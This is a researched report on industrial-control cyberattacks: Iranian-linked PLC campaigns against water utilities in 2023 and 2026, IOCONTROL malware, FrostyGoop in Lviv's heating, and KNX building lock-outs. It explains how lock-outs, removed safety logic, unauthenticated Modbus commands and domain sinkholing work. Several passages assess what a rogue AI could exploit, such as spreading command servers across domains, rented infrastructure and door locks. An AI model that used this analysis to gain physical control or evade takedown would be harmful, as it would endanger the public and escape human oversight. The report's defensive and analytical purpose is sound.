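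Warnings came quickly but did not reach everyone in time. CISA issued a public alert on 28 November, two days before the water went off in Erris. *Active Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs* (2023), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, followed on 1 December, when the homes were already without water. The centre then identified all the vulnerable equipment in Ireland and notified the owners. That is far better than the response the German researchers got when they wrote to four plants about exposed controllers, though the job is much easier in a small country with one model to look for. In the United States, the campaign continued into January.

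### The programs that are still out there

In an advisory last updated in July 2026, about thirty months after the campaign ended, the FBI and CISA write that the malicious code from 2023 "continues to be observed to date". The advisory covers the 2026 attacks on American controllers, which the agencies call similar to the 2023 campaign without naming CyberAv3ngers as the culprit.

This could mean that investigators are finding old controllers nobody has cleaned, or that someone is loading the same code onto new ones. The agencies don't say how many devices are involved or whether any are still online.

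If these are old infections, they are less useful to an intruder than they sound. A controller with an empty program doesn't run anything, so its owner must have replaced it, wired around it, switched to manual operation or stopped needing the equipment. Otherwise the pump would have been off since 2023 and someone would have complained. The empty program is therefore most likely to survive on controllers that nobody is using, which are no help to an intruder who wants to move water.

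The code is useful as a marker, because it shows that a device was once open to the internet and that its owner has not looked after it since. If the device is still online, the group may be able to get back in using the passwords and connection settings it left behind. It could then load a working program or use the controller to explore the rest of the owner's network, a risk that CISA raised in its account of the original campaign. But the group would have to do all of that afresh, and a pump starting by itself might bring someone to the pump house. The empty program doesn't give the group lasting control, although the open connection might.

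### IOCONTROL

The group also installed malware called IOCONTROL on internet-connected devices, including routers, cameras, firewalls, industrial controllers and fuel-station equipment. Claroty, a security company, analysed a copy and reported in *Inside a New OT/IoT Cyberweapon* that someone registered the internet domain behind it on 23 November 2023, the day after the break-ins at American water facilities began. So the group was apparently preparing a way to stay inside other machines unnoticed while it was putting slogans on pump screens.

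The malware started again whenever the device restarted, then contacted a command server and waited for orders from the attackers. It could run commands, search for other devices nearby and delete itself, and one version could wipe the device's memory. In September 2024 none of the antivirus engines on a public malware-scanning site detected Claroty's sample, but 21 of them did by 10 December.

*Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025) counts more than 400 infected devices. Wylie works for Dragos, which calls the attackers BAUXITE and finds strong technical overlaps with CyberAv3ngers but does not treat the two as identical. He does not class IOCONTROL as industrial malware, because it contains nothing written for industrial equipment and would run equally well on a handheld games console. The malware gave the attackers control of the small computer inside a device. To make that device do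 anything physical, they would still have had to find out what it was connected to and send suitable commands.

This came closest to mattering at fuel stations. Claroty's sample came from a payment terminal, where an attacker could have shut off the fuel and possibly stolen customers' card details. The card details would have been more useful to the attacker than the pumps, which can only deliver fuel if someone is there to collect it. CyberAv3ngers claimed to have attacked 200 stations in Israel and the United States. Wylie reports that a group of fuel-management devices did go offline, but only because the attackers, who wanted to keep control of them, made a mistake while installing the malware.

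IOCONTROL is still better evidence of lasting access than anything at Aliquippa or Erris. Claroty found signs of a renewed campaign in July and August 2024, and the attackers may have been able to send commands to some devices for months. It is not known whether they used that ability to move anything.

In February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned six officials of the IRGC's cyber command, including its head, Hamid Reza Lashgarian, for the attacks, according to Tenable's *What to Know About CyberAv3ngers*. The State Department has also offered up to $10 million for information about a hacker affiliated with CyberAv3ngers, as The Record's *US offering $10 million for info on Iranian hackers behind IOControl malware* reports. The sanctions don't seem to have slowed the group much. Dragos saw BAUXITE break into firewalls in April and May 2024, including some at an American company's oil rigs,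 and scan the internet for more industrial devices in June and July.

Losing a domain name probably hurt the group's access more. By the time Dragos published its report in February 2025, someone had "sinkholed" the domain that IOCONTROL used to find its command server, which means redirecting its traffic to a computer that the attackers don't control. Dragos doesn't say who did it. Sinkholing doesn't require seizing the server or touching the infected devices. An infected fuel terminal would still try to contact the same domain, but it would no longer reach the attackers. This single change could cut them off from hundreds of devices at once.

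A more careful intruder could send its commands through many domains and servers, and a rogue AI would have good reason to do so. But the companies that own them could still shut them off, and the intruder would have to keep paying for them to maintain its access. Tenable describes leaked internal records that track domain registrations, rented servers in Europe and cryptocurrency payments, and it connects these records with the Iranian operation.

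Taking a domain also doesn't repair the infected devices or change their passwords, so an attacker who finds them again can install a new version that connects to a different address. Securonix was still treating IOCONTROL as an active threat in 2026. If that is correct, the group must have set up a new command address, and it would have to break back into any device it had not redirected before losing the old one.

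## The attacks on US water systems in 2026

In July 2026 intruders targeted more than 100 exposed systems at American water and wastewater utilities. This was the largest test so far of a bulk attack on exposed controllers, since CyberAv3ngers had broken into 75 devices over about three months in 2023. In the towns that have given details, the attacks mostly created a lot of extra work for staff. The FBI also found a quieter and more worrying attack at one American site, where the intruders removed the protections from a controller's program and left the equipment running as usual.

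### From March to August

By March 2026 a group of hackers had begun disrupting controllers at American local governments, water utilities and energy organisations. The FBI, CISA and four other agencies said in an advisory on 7 April that the group was Iranian-affiliated. The FBI and CISA said the hackers had copied programs from controllers and falsified readings on operator screens, and that a few victims had suffered interruptions and lost money. In announcing the advisory, the EPA added that the hackers had wiped configurations and used software to tamper with sensors. The agencies thought the group had stepped up its attacks because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

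When the agencies updated their advisory on 22 July, FBI and CISA reported that the intruders were also changing and deleting control logic, and that they had expanded from one manufacturer's controllers to those of at least three. The agencies don't date these developments, so some may have happened before April and been discovered later.

Four days after the update, a different kind of attack began. On 26 and 27 July, intruders hit the water systems of more than 30 communities in Minnesota. State officials announced the attacks on 28 July. They didn't ask residents to change their drinking habits, according to ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026). By 30 July, the FBI had reports from utilities in at least seven states. On 1 August, Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were operating safely, according to an official cited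 in Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). By late August, the total was at least 12 states, according to Alger's *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month* (2026), which also lists confirmed attacks in Alabama, Georgia, New Jersey and South Dakota.

The figure of more than 100, the first federal count, comes from guidance that CISA published on 21 August. Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes CISA as describing malicious activity "targeting over 100 internet-exposed systems". The count may therefore include systems that intruders never got into, and several systems in the same town. It also covers the whole of July, so it may include victims of the Iranian-affiliated campaign as well as victims of the wave that began on 26 July. Even 100 separate utilities would be fewer than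 one in a thousand of the country's water systems.

Minnesota accounts for a surprisingly large part of the total, perhaps a third if the state and CISA were counting the same things. A shared contractor might explain this. The FBI and EPA noticed that third parties had supplied several victims with similar network setups, and a contractor who installs the same modem and controller with the same settings in 20 towns repeats any mistake in all of them. Minnesota may also have been quicker than other states to ask its utilities what had happened.

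### How a lock-out stops the water

In the July wave, intruders changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers. The staff's computers kept trying to connect at the old addresses and could no longer reach the controllers. Anyone who found a controller at its new address would still need a password that only the intruder knew.

Neither change alters the control logic. If this happened to the made-up tank on the hill, the controller would keep reading the water level and starting and stopping the pump. The town would notice nothing, but staff would see their screen stop updating and would no longer be able to change the setpoint.

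The FBI and EPA report that some utilities nevertheless lost pressure or had flooding, but they don't explain how. One likely reason is that the parts of a water system are often miles apart. One controller may read the water level in the tank and send it by modem to another that runs the pump at the well. If an intruder changes the address of either controller, the pump's controller stops receiving the level. The pump may then keep running until the tank overflows or, if it was off, stay off until the pipes lose pressure. Careful programmers have the pump switch to a timer when the messages stop, but some small systems probably lack this safeguard.

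Regaining access will often take a visit to the site. The manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, published instructions for getting back into one of the affected models when nobody knows the password. CISA also advised utilities to keep a clean copy of each controller's program, which they can reload after a lock-out. A utility without a copy may have to find the contractor who wrote the program, perhaps many years ago, and hope they kept one.

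The July intruders could reach water equipment in at least seven states, but they lost much of that access within days. They changed the controllers' addresses, which very probably cut them off as well as the owners. A rogue AI that wanted to use the pumps would have had no reason to do this.

### Two hours in Braham

Recovery times are patchy, and the clearest figure comes from Braham, a small city in Minnesota.

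| Where | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Water plant stopped | About two hours |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Staff switched to manual operation | Duration not clear |
| Clayton County, Georgia | Boil-water advisory, reportedly for 300,000 customers | Duration not clear |
| Rapid City, South Dakota | Attack on a wastewater lift station, with no effect on services | Staff contained it quickly |
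| Nine Michigan systems | Attacked, but no unsafe operation | All operating safely by 1 August |
| Unnamed utilities that reported to the FBI | Loss of pressure, flooding | FBI gives no durations |
| Unnamed utilities in CISA's alert | Boil-water notices, "sustained manual operations" | CISA gives no durations |

The Clayton County number probably counts everyone the utility serves, since the whole county has only about 300,000 residents. It doesn't mean that 300,000 households lost pressure or that anyone drank contaminated water.

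Boil-water notices are usually a precaution. Pressure in the pipes keeps dirt out by pushing clean water outwards through any leak. The FBI and EPA warn that when the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in. The utility then has to assume the water is contaminated until laboratory tests come back, and a standard test for bacteria takes about a day. A two-hour stoppage can therefore leave people boiling water for a day or more after the pumps have restarted and the intruder has gone, so the length of a notice is not a reliable measure of how long the intruder had control.

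Manual operation can last much longer than the notices. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, cites US officials who said that utilities in several states took their systems offline and ran them by hand. Some presumably did so as a precaution. Even if no intruder got in, a utility that has removed the modem from a pump station must send someone there until it has a safer connection. A few weeks of this is expensive for a town with two or three water staff, and it may well be the largest cost of the attacks, though nobody has published a figure.

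The federal notices of 30 July report no poisoned water, injuries or wrecked equipment, and they mention no ransom demand. ESEMag's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities* reports that Rapid City's public works director said the city's water remained safe. According to WWD's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*, the attack there was on a lift station, which pumps sewage uphill, and staff identified it quickly. Alger's conclusion that the attacks caused no significant disruption is fair for the country as a whole, but perhaps not for Braham.

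Luck and good preparation both limited the harm, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* credits staff who quickly isolated the affected systems, preventing major risks to public health. But the intruders also chose a method that became obvious within minutes or hours. The attacks are good evidence that American utilities can cope when a controller stops responding, but much weaker evidence about how they would cope with one that responds normally while reporting false data.

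### The program that kept working

The attack described in the 22 July update was the second kind. At one American victim, whose industry the agencies don't name, the intruders loaded a program that still ran the equipment but overrode its safe limits. The FBI and CISA also report that changes to control logic disabled shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could enter a dangerous state without warning to the operators. They describe only one victim in detail but don't say how many sites this happened at, so there may have been others.

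At the tank on the hill, a change like this could go unnoticed for weeks or months, because the water normally stays below the level that would have set off the alarm the intruder removed. If the pump's electrical switch then stuck on, nobody would find out until the float switch cut the power. The intruder could also return and raise the setpoint to try to make the tank overflow, and only the float switch would be left to prevent it.

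Overfilling a water tank does little harm, but a similar change to a boiler, or to the equipment that adds chlorine to drinking water, could injure people before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

This attack is more dangerous than a lock-out because it gives staff no reason to act. Manual fallback worked at Aliquippa and Plymouth because people knew they had a problem, but it doesn't help a utility whose screens all look normal.

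Removing only the safety logic is also much more work for the intruder, who has to copy the program out of the controller, work out which instructions protect the equipment and which run it, change the protective ones without breaking the others, and load the result back. A mistake would probably stop the process and bring someone to look. The intruder then has to do most of this again at the next site. A lock-out is the same job on every controller of a given model, and the intruder needn't know what the controller runs. The empty programs of 2023 were nearly as easy to reuse.

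Reused code could reduce the work needed to attack each additional site. Engineers often write a block of code once and reuse it throughout a program. If a contractor has used the same blocks for many customers, an intruder who understands one site already understands a good deal about the others. The July update includes new guidance on finding malicious changes inside these reusable blocks.

The altered programs may also be more common than they appear, because one that works properly may go unnoticed until something else fails, whereas operators notice every lock-out. During the July wave, at least one organisation reported that its controllers' programs had been modified, which it discovered only after noticing discrepancies at several of its sites. So the two methods overlapped in at least one place, and a utility that recovered from a lock-out can't assume that nothing else changed.

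Operators who recover too quickly can leave an intruder's changes in place. The agencies recommend turning a controller's key switch to "Run", but the FBI and EPA warn that this also locks in whatever program the controller holds at the time. The agencies also warn that a backup made after the break-in may contain the malicious logic.

To direct a machine over weeks or months, an intruder who has altered its program also needs a way back in. If the owner unplugs the modem, the altered program stays in the controller and could still do harm, but the intruder can no longer tell it what to do. The FBI and CISA report one case in which intruders installed remote-access software on victims' modems, which could provide that way back in. They don't say how long the software stayed there or whether anyone used it to move a pump or a valve.

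The intruders still have the project files they copied, which show how each plant works and where its limits are. An owner can disconnect a controller in a minute, but that doesn't get the file back. If the same controller goes back online next year with the same program and wiring, whoever holds the file will already have much of the preparation for an attack done.

### Who was responsible

The evidence of Iranian involvement is a good deal stronger for the attacks in the April advisory than for the July lock-outs, though much of the press treated all the 2026 incidents as one Iranian campaign.

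Seven US agencies assess that an Iranian-affiliated group carried out the attacks that began by March. They mention CyberAv3ngers only as the group behind similar attacks in 2023. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the 2026 campaign to CyberAv3ngers.

The government and Unit 42 are clearly describing the same operation. Of the 21 server addresses that the FBI and CISA published in their April and July lists, 18 also appear in Unit 42's list, as reproduced in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). The overlap shouldn't count as independent confirmation, though, because the FBI's list was public for months before Unit 42 published, and researchers would naturally start from it.

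Neither the FBI and EPA's notice nor CISA's alert on the July attacks names a culprit. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, obtained a memo to the water industry that mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence tying it to the Minnesota hacks. The news site The Register reported that a single Iranian state-sponsored group was most likely responsible and was testing methods for something larger. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* repeats that report but calls it speculation. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is more confident, calling the attacks Iranian and "months in the making" in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026).

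Iran is a reasonable suspect because the wave hit the same sector in the same summer, during the same hostilities, and the altered programs at one July victim resemble the earlier method. But the July intruders went after older and different models of Rockwell controller and mostly did something much cruder. The April advisory had already made it public that American controllers were open to the internet, so a second group, or a few people with no government behind them, could have managed a lock-out. Iranian involvement seems more likely than not, but nobody has shown it publicly.

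### Eighteen months of rented servers

Unit 42 published its findings on 30 November, after working with the product-security team at Siemens, one of the manufacturers whose controllers the group targeted. The report is the best account so far of what it takes to prepare an operation like this.

The group built up its equipment between January 2025 and July 2026. ThreatRoundup counts more than 65 machines, which the group rented from six European hosting companies and loaded with the ordinary software that engineers use to program controllers. It had held one of them since January 2024, more than two years before the April advisory. On one day in November 2025, nine of the machines sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations. In March 2026 the group exchanged industrial commands with the networks of American state governments and universities. Its targets also included the British energy sector.

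The attacks had started by March 2026, about fourteen months into the group's preparations, so "eighteen months of preparation" is slightly misleading. The group kept preparing while it attacked. Each month from March to June, it added software for another family of industrial equipment to one server in Switzerland, and the public warning in April evidently didn't interrupt this.

The group may have lost some servers because of the warning, but the July update links it to seven new addresses that it began using between May and July. According to the dates in that update, all eight addresses in the FBI's April list had gone out of use by the end of March, so utilities that blocked them were blocking machines the group had probably already abandoned.

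The group needed no custom malware, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). It probably connected with standard engineering software, so its traffic could look like an engineer's normal work. Siemens reported no previously unknown flaws in its products. The company has an interest in saying so, but its statement fits the other evidence, because an attacker doesn't need an unknown flaw to get into a controller that accepts commands from anyone.

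Because the 2026 intruders connected to the controllers directly, defenders can't cut them off by seizing a single domain, as they could with IOCONTROL, and the group can replace a blocked server by renting another. Defenders have to close the connection at each site separately. Direct access is also easy to end at any one site, because the owner can unplug a modem without finding or understanding anything the intruder has done.

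None of this would be difficult for a rogue AI with some money, since it could do the work remotely with rented servers, commercial software and patience. The preparation let CyberAv3ngers reach many makes of equipment. Nothing that Unit 42 or the agencies have published suggests that the group also kept access to any one plant for long, although a group that did would presumably try to hide it.

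### Whether the controllers came off the internet

On 30 July CISA urged utilities to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible and to route any remote connection through a protected gateway. Its August guidance explained how utilities could find their own exposed equipment. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) notes that many of the July targets had a controller wired straight to a cellular modem, with no firewall or gateway in between. Federal agencies issued a separate warning in August about Siemens controllers. WWD reports that attackers were finding these controllers with internet scanning services and AI-assisted scripts.

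All of this was advice, but *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes growing support for minimum security standards, more money for utilities and better sharing of intelligence. In August, Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would expand the EPA's authority over cybersecurity at water systems and fund protective measures. The funding matters at least as much as the authority. A small utility can unplug a modem for free, but it then has to pay someone to drive to the pump station, and it may not be able to afford or maintain the gateway that would properly fix the problem. Without funding, some utilities will probably plug the modem back in once the news coverage stops.

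No public figure shows whether exposure fell after July. Censys's count of exposed Rockwell hosts on the day of CISA's warning would serve as a baseline, but a fair comparison would need a second count made the same way over a similar period. Many controllers connect only intermittently, so two snapshots could differ by hundreds even if utilities did nothing. The lock-outs would also distort a comparison slightly, because a controller knocked offline by an intruder disappears from scans just like one its owner has secured.

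The Unitronics attacks also produced urgent warnings and wide publicity, but the number of exposed industrial hosts worldwide still rose slightly over the next two years. On 4 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that the hackers were back and that researchers considered the group more capable than before. The hackers presumably expect to find enough controllers still online to make the attacks worthwhile.

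## Heating and building controls: Lviv in 2024 and a German office building in 2021

Most of the recent attacks have hit water utilities, but much of the exposed equipment in the United States runs buildings. An intruder can turn off a building's heating in a second, but the building takes hours to get cold. In January 2024, intruders cut off the heating to part of Lviv, a city in western Ukraine, in freezing weather. In 2021, other intruders disabled most of the automatic equipment in a German office building, and for weeks people had to switch the lights on and off at the circuit breakers.

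### Cold water in Lviv

Lviv has district heating. A central plant heats water and pumps it through underground pipes to neighbourhoods, where small installations called heating points transfer the heat to the radiators and taps of nearby buildings.

In Lviv's Sykhiv district, 324 heating points stopped working at 2:00 a.m. on 23 January 2024, according to city council figures in UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* (2024). LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) puts the district's population at about 100,000. The heating utility blamed hackers the same day. The mayor, Andriy Sadovyi, said only that the city suspected outside interference and was checking.

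Six months later, Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) of Dragos, who had details of the investigation from Ukraine's security service, published a technical account, *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*. They report that the intruders replaced the built-in software on the heating controllers with an older version that lacked the monitoring the utility used, so staff could no longer see what was happening. The intruders also made the controllers report false measurements. According to SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City's Residents Without Heating*, the controllers reported cold water as hot, so the system stopped heating the water and pumped it cold to people's homes.

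False readings can make a control loop fail even when the rest of it works correctly. If the setpoint is 60°C and the water is at 15°C, but the reading is 60°C, the controller adds no heat because the reading matches the setpoint. An engineer who checked the setpoint and the program would find nothing wrong with either. The intruders did not try to destroy the controllers, which probably helped the utility recover quickly.

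The attackers may have been in the utility's network since 17 April 2023, 280 days before the attack. Graham and colleagues think they probably got in through a router exposed to the internet. The router, four servers and the heating controllers were not properly separated, so little stopped an intruder who reached one from reaching the rest. That April the attackers installed a backdoor, then apparently did little until 30 November, when they stole login details.

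It isn't clear whether the attackers were waiting for winter or were busy elsewhere, but their long access let them choose which night to attack. The same attack in May would have done less harm, because people would have lost hot water but wouldn't have needed heating.

### How many homes, and for how long

Accounts of the damage differ widely. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* quotes the security service. *FrostyGoop. A second look at the Lviv heating incident*, by Trout, a company that sells industrial network security, summarises a rebuttal of Dragos published under the name SCADASEC.

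| Account | What lost heat | How long |
|---|---|---|
| City council, on the day | 324 heating points | 175 working by 9:30 a.m., the rest expected by 9:00 p.m. |
| Security service | More than 600 households | "Temporary" |
| Graham and colleagues | Over 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days |
| SCADASEC | 324 heating units | Half back in six hours, all in thirteen |

The first two columns can be reconciled, because "households" may be a mistranslation of the Ukrainian word *budynok*, which can mean either a house or an apartment building. If the 324 heating points served 600 buildings, each supplied about two. With 100,000 residents, each building would house roughly 170 people, which is reasonable for apartment blocks. Six hundred households would be perhaps 1,500 people, far too few for 324 heating points. Dragos later wrote of about 100,000 customers, but that equals the population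 of the whole district and is best read as an upper limit.

The disagreement over how long the outage lasted matters more. Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack* quotes the mayor as saying, apparently later on 23 January, that the heating was back but only 30% of the hot water was. UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored* cites a city council statement, apparently from the next morning, that every building in Sykhiv had heating and 98% had hot water. So "almost two days" is probably how long the utility took to fix everything, counting from the late evening of 22 January. Axios' *A malware strain is threatening critical services* (2024) described this as nearly two days in which civilians had no heating in subzero temperatures, but more than half the heating points were running again within seven and a half hours, and most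 of the others probably within a day.

SCADASEC also questions whether the attack happened the way Dragos describes. It objects that this model of controller mainly reads heat meters, and that the only such device linked to the malware was in Romania. The second objection is a good one. Dragos found the malware, which it named FrostyGoop, in April 2024 and at first thought someone had written it for testing. A settings file that came with it contained the address of a controller of the same make as those in Lviv. That suggests someone had aimed the malware at this kind of equipment, but it doesn't show that the malware was used in Lviv, which Dragos presents as an assessment.

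The first objection is weaker. Graham and colleagues cite the manufacturer's description of the controllers as equipment for running district heating, and they report that a forensic examination found the intruders' machines had sent commands directly to the controllers. The evidence for the attack is therefore fairly good, though it is less certain that the intruders used FrostyGoop. Which program sent the commands matters little for judging what an intruder could do with a heating system.

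### Why a valid command is enough

FrostyGoop sends commands in Modbus, a protocol created in 1979 for one maker's controllers and since adopted across the industry for all kinds of equipment. A Modbus device keeps its readings and settings in numbered slots called registers. Each message specifies a register to read, or a register to change and its new value. The device checks that the message is complete and that the register exists, then carries out the command.

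Modbus, like some other industrial protocols, has no authentication, so a device does not check who sent a message. Its error checks catch messages garbled by electrical noise, but a well-formed message from an intruder passes them. This design was reasonable when the wires ran between cabinets in a locked building, but it became a serious weakness once owners connected those wires to networks that strangers could reach.

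MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, describes the Lviv commands as legitimate. Trout points out that a controller can't distinguish them from commands from the engineer who normally runs it. A software update wouldn't fix this, since the controller is working as its makers intended. The owner has to block network access to the controller or put a filter in front of it that lets only certain machines change its settings.

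FrostyGoop could therefore be very simple. It reads registers, writes to them and keeps a log. Mark Graham of Dragos called it "a simple tool" in CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack*, and warned that it was getting easier to attack industrial equipment with few resources. No antivirus product detected FrostyGoop when Dragos found it.

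Modbus doesn't specify what each register holds. Register 12 might hold the water temperature on one machine and the fan speed on another. An intruder has to work this out from manuals, from the utility's own files or by experiment. At Lviv the affected controllers were all of one make, so what the intruders learned about one would have applied to many of the others. Graham and colleagues count more than 46,000 internet-exposed devices worldwide that use Modbus, but an intruder would have to repeat this work for each kind of installation.

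### An office building without working light switches

In many modern offices, the light switch sends a message to a small device in the ceiling or a cabinet, which turns on the power, instead of being wired to the light. Similar devices run the heating, ventilation and window shutters, and together they make up a building automation system. *(in)security in building automation* (Brandstetter, 2017) gives the example of heating that comes on before the first employee arrives. Older systems used their own cables, but many now have versions that work over ordinary computer networks, which makes them easier to reach from outside.

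In October 2021 a German engineering firm contacted Limes Security because it had lost control of an office building whose automation it had installed. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that someone had got in through an unprotected internet connection, erased the programs on three-quarters of the building's several hundred devices and locked them with a new password. Staff had to turn the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers. Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022) reports that they also lost control of the heating, ventilation and shutters, and that a dentist in the building had to stop work because there was no compressed air for the drill.

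The password was a security feature of KNX, a building automation standard common in Europe. Owners can set a password on their devices, and nobody can remove it without knowing it. The firm in Germany had never set one, so the intruders set their own. KNX's instructions told owners who had lost a password to return the device to its manufacturer, but most manufacturers couldn't recover it either. *House of Br1cks*, a presentation by Eberstaller, one of the Limes researchers, says that every vendor the firm contacted considered the devices dead and recommended replacing them, at a cost of more than $100,000.

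The firm still had copies of the erased programs, so it needed only the password. The devices responded too slowly for guessing to be practical. The researchers' published estimates of how long guessing would take range from over a year to four years, but at Eberstaller's figure of about ten guesses a second, trying all 4.3 billion possible keys would take more than 13 years.

The researchers asked for four of the locked devices and tried to read the password from the memory chips. Two types had protected memory, but a third did not, so they copied its contents. They tried every stretch of the copied data that could be the password and found it after 45 minutes. The same password opened all four devices, which came from different makers. The firm entered it in its engineering software and had the building working within half an hour, after several weeks of manual control. In a slide, Eberstaller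 credited the recovery to security vulnerabilities.

The firm was lucky that one manufacturer had left a chip unprotected and that the intruders had used one password for the whole building. Peter Panholzer, another of the researchers, said that a different password for each device would have made recovery much harder. A simple program could generate and record hundreds of passwords, so a more careful intruder might have forced the owner to buy new equipment.

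The intruders also had firmer control of the building than most of the people who locked American water utilities out of their controllers had of those systems. As long as the internet connection stayed open, they could probably have loaded their own programs onto devices that the owner could not change. Instead, they wiped the devices and left no ransom demand. The system kept no logs, so investigators had nothing to trace them with, and a decoy that Limes set up had caught nobody when Dark Reading published its story.

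By then a second European firm had reported a very similar lock-out. The intruders had probably come in through a network device that builders had installed temporarily and forgotten to remove. By November 2022 the researchers knew of at least 20 affected buildings. The real number may well be higher, since a firm that replaced its equipment would have had no reason to call Limes. Panholzer said the attacks had slowed but not stopped.

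Manufacturers knew about the problem by January 2022, when the equipment maker ABB warned in a bulletin, *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"*, that intelligent building installations were increasingly becoming targets. In a CISA advisory, the KNX Association now recommends that installers set the key themselves and give it to the building's owner. That would have prevented this lock-out, provided the key was secure. Küppers, Schuba and colleagues later found a new high-risk flaw in how the keys work (*Security analysis of the KNX smart building protocol*).

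### How quickly a building gets cold

A heated building loses warmth roughly in proportion to the difference between the temperatures inside and outside. If the heating stops, the indoor temperature after *t* hours is

T = T_out + (T_in − T_out) × e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the time constant, is the number of hours the building takes to lose about 63% of the difference. A heavy, well-insulated building has a longer time constant than a light or draughty one.

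The table applies this to two made-up buildings with time constants of 60 and 30 hours. Both start at 20°C, and it is −5°C outside. Dragos says only that temperatures in Lviv were below zero, but −5°C is close to the average January low of −5.7°C given in weatherandclimate.eu's *Weather in Lviv*. The calculation ignores sunshine, cooking and electric heaters, all of which would slow the cooling.

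| Time without heating | Matching point in the Lviv accounts | Heavy building | Draughty building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 hours | More than half the heating points back | 17°C | 14°C |
| 13 hours | All back, according to SCADASEC | 15°C | 11°C |
| 19 hours | The utility's target for full recovery | 13°C | 8°C |
| 48 hours | Slightly longer than Dragos's "almost two days" | 6°C | 0°C |

At 14°C, a healthy adult can keep warm with a coat. At 6°C, elderly people and babies are in danger, and at 0°C pipes may start to freeze, causing damage that could last long after the heating returns. The length of Lviv's outage therefore affects how close the attack came to hurting people, and accounts disagree on whether it lasted thirteen hours or nearly two days. None of them mentions a death or injury.

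The intruder has to keep the heating off for this whole period, and fails if the owner regains control even once. Removing the monitoring from the controllers and starting in the middle of the night were sensible ways to gain a few more hours. But up to 100,000 people in Sykhiv could feel that their radiators were cold, and the utility had restarted 175 heating points by 9:30 in the morning.

An intruder could make a much smaller change, such as lowering the temperature by one degree all winter. The owner might never notice, but hardly anyone would be harmed. An intruder could do more damage unnoticed to stored goods, such as the grain in the Canadian silo, because nobody lives there to notice the change.

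People have time to respond only when the controlled process is slow. The dentist's drill stopped as soon as the air pressure fell. A crowded server room can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling, and a door unlocks at once. Dark Reading mentions a 2016 ransomware attack that affected room locks at an Austrian hotel, and another attack that year that flooded the heating systems of two Finnish apartment buildings with internet traffic. Locks may be the most useful of these systems to a rogue AI with a human accomplice, because unlocking a door once is enough to let someone in.

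An intruder who attacks a heating system has the best chance of doing serious harm by making recovery slow, and missiles do this far better than false readings. After a Russian attack on 9 January 2026, nearly 6,000 homes in Kyiv had no heating because the pumps and control boards had no electricity, according to the city's mayor in GBH's *Ukrainians are sharing hacks online on how to survive winter power cuts* (2026). Crews worked around the clock to restore power to nearly all of those homes, but another attack cut it off again less than two weeks after the first. In Lviv, the pipes, pumps and controllers were intact, and staff only had to get them working properly again. The intruders behind coordinated attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 had a larger target, a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes destructive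 activity against renewable energy sites on the same day.

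## Attacks that damaged equipment: Iranian steel in 2022 and Polish wind and solar farms in 2025

Two groups of hackers seem to have broken equipment, unlike the intruders in Lviv and the German office building. In June 2022 a machine in an Iranian steelworks spilled molten steel and started a fire, and a group of hackers claimed responsibility. In December 2025 hackers ruined controllers at wind and solar farms across Poland. The evidence is much better for the Polish attack, but only the Iranian one may have damaged heavy machinery.

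### A fire in a steelworks

On Monday 27 June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow announced that it had attacked three of Iran's biggest steelmakers, Mobarakeh, Khuzestan and Hormozgan. It also released a video that appears to come from a factory's security cameras. In the footage, as Tidy describes it in *Predatory Sparrow*, staff leave one area, and then molten steel pours out of a machine and a fire breaks out. At the end, people spray the flames with hoses. Debre (2022) reports in *Cyberattack forces Iran steel company to halt production* that the machine was on a line that makes billets, which are bars of half-finished steel.

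It isn't certain which steelworks this was. Debre reports that the group presented the footage as coming from Khuzestan Steel, in the south-west. Tidy, writing two weeks later, places the fire at Mobarakeh Steel, hundreds of kilometres away in central Iran. Mobarakeh's chief executive said that the attack had not affected operations and that nobody was hurt.

Khuzestan Steel acknowledged that its plant had to stop work until further notice "due to technical problems" following "cyberattacks", according to The Times of Israel's *Cyberattack forces Iranian state-owned steel plant to stop production*. Its chief executive, Amin Ebrahimi, said the attack had failed and that he expected everything to be back to normal by the end of the day. On the same Monday, he told an Iranian news agency that the production line was already working, according to Iran International's *Cyberattack Hits Iran’s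 Major Steel Companies* (2022).

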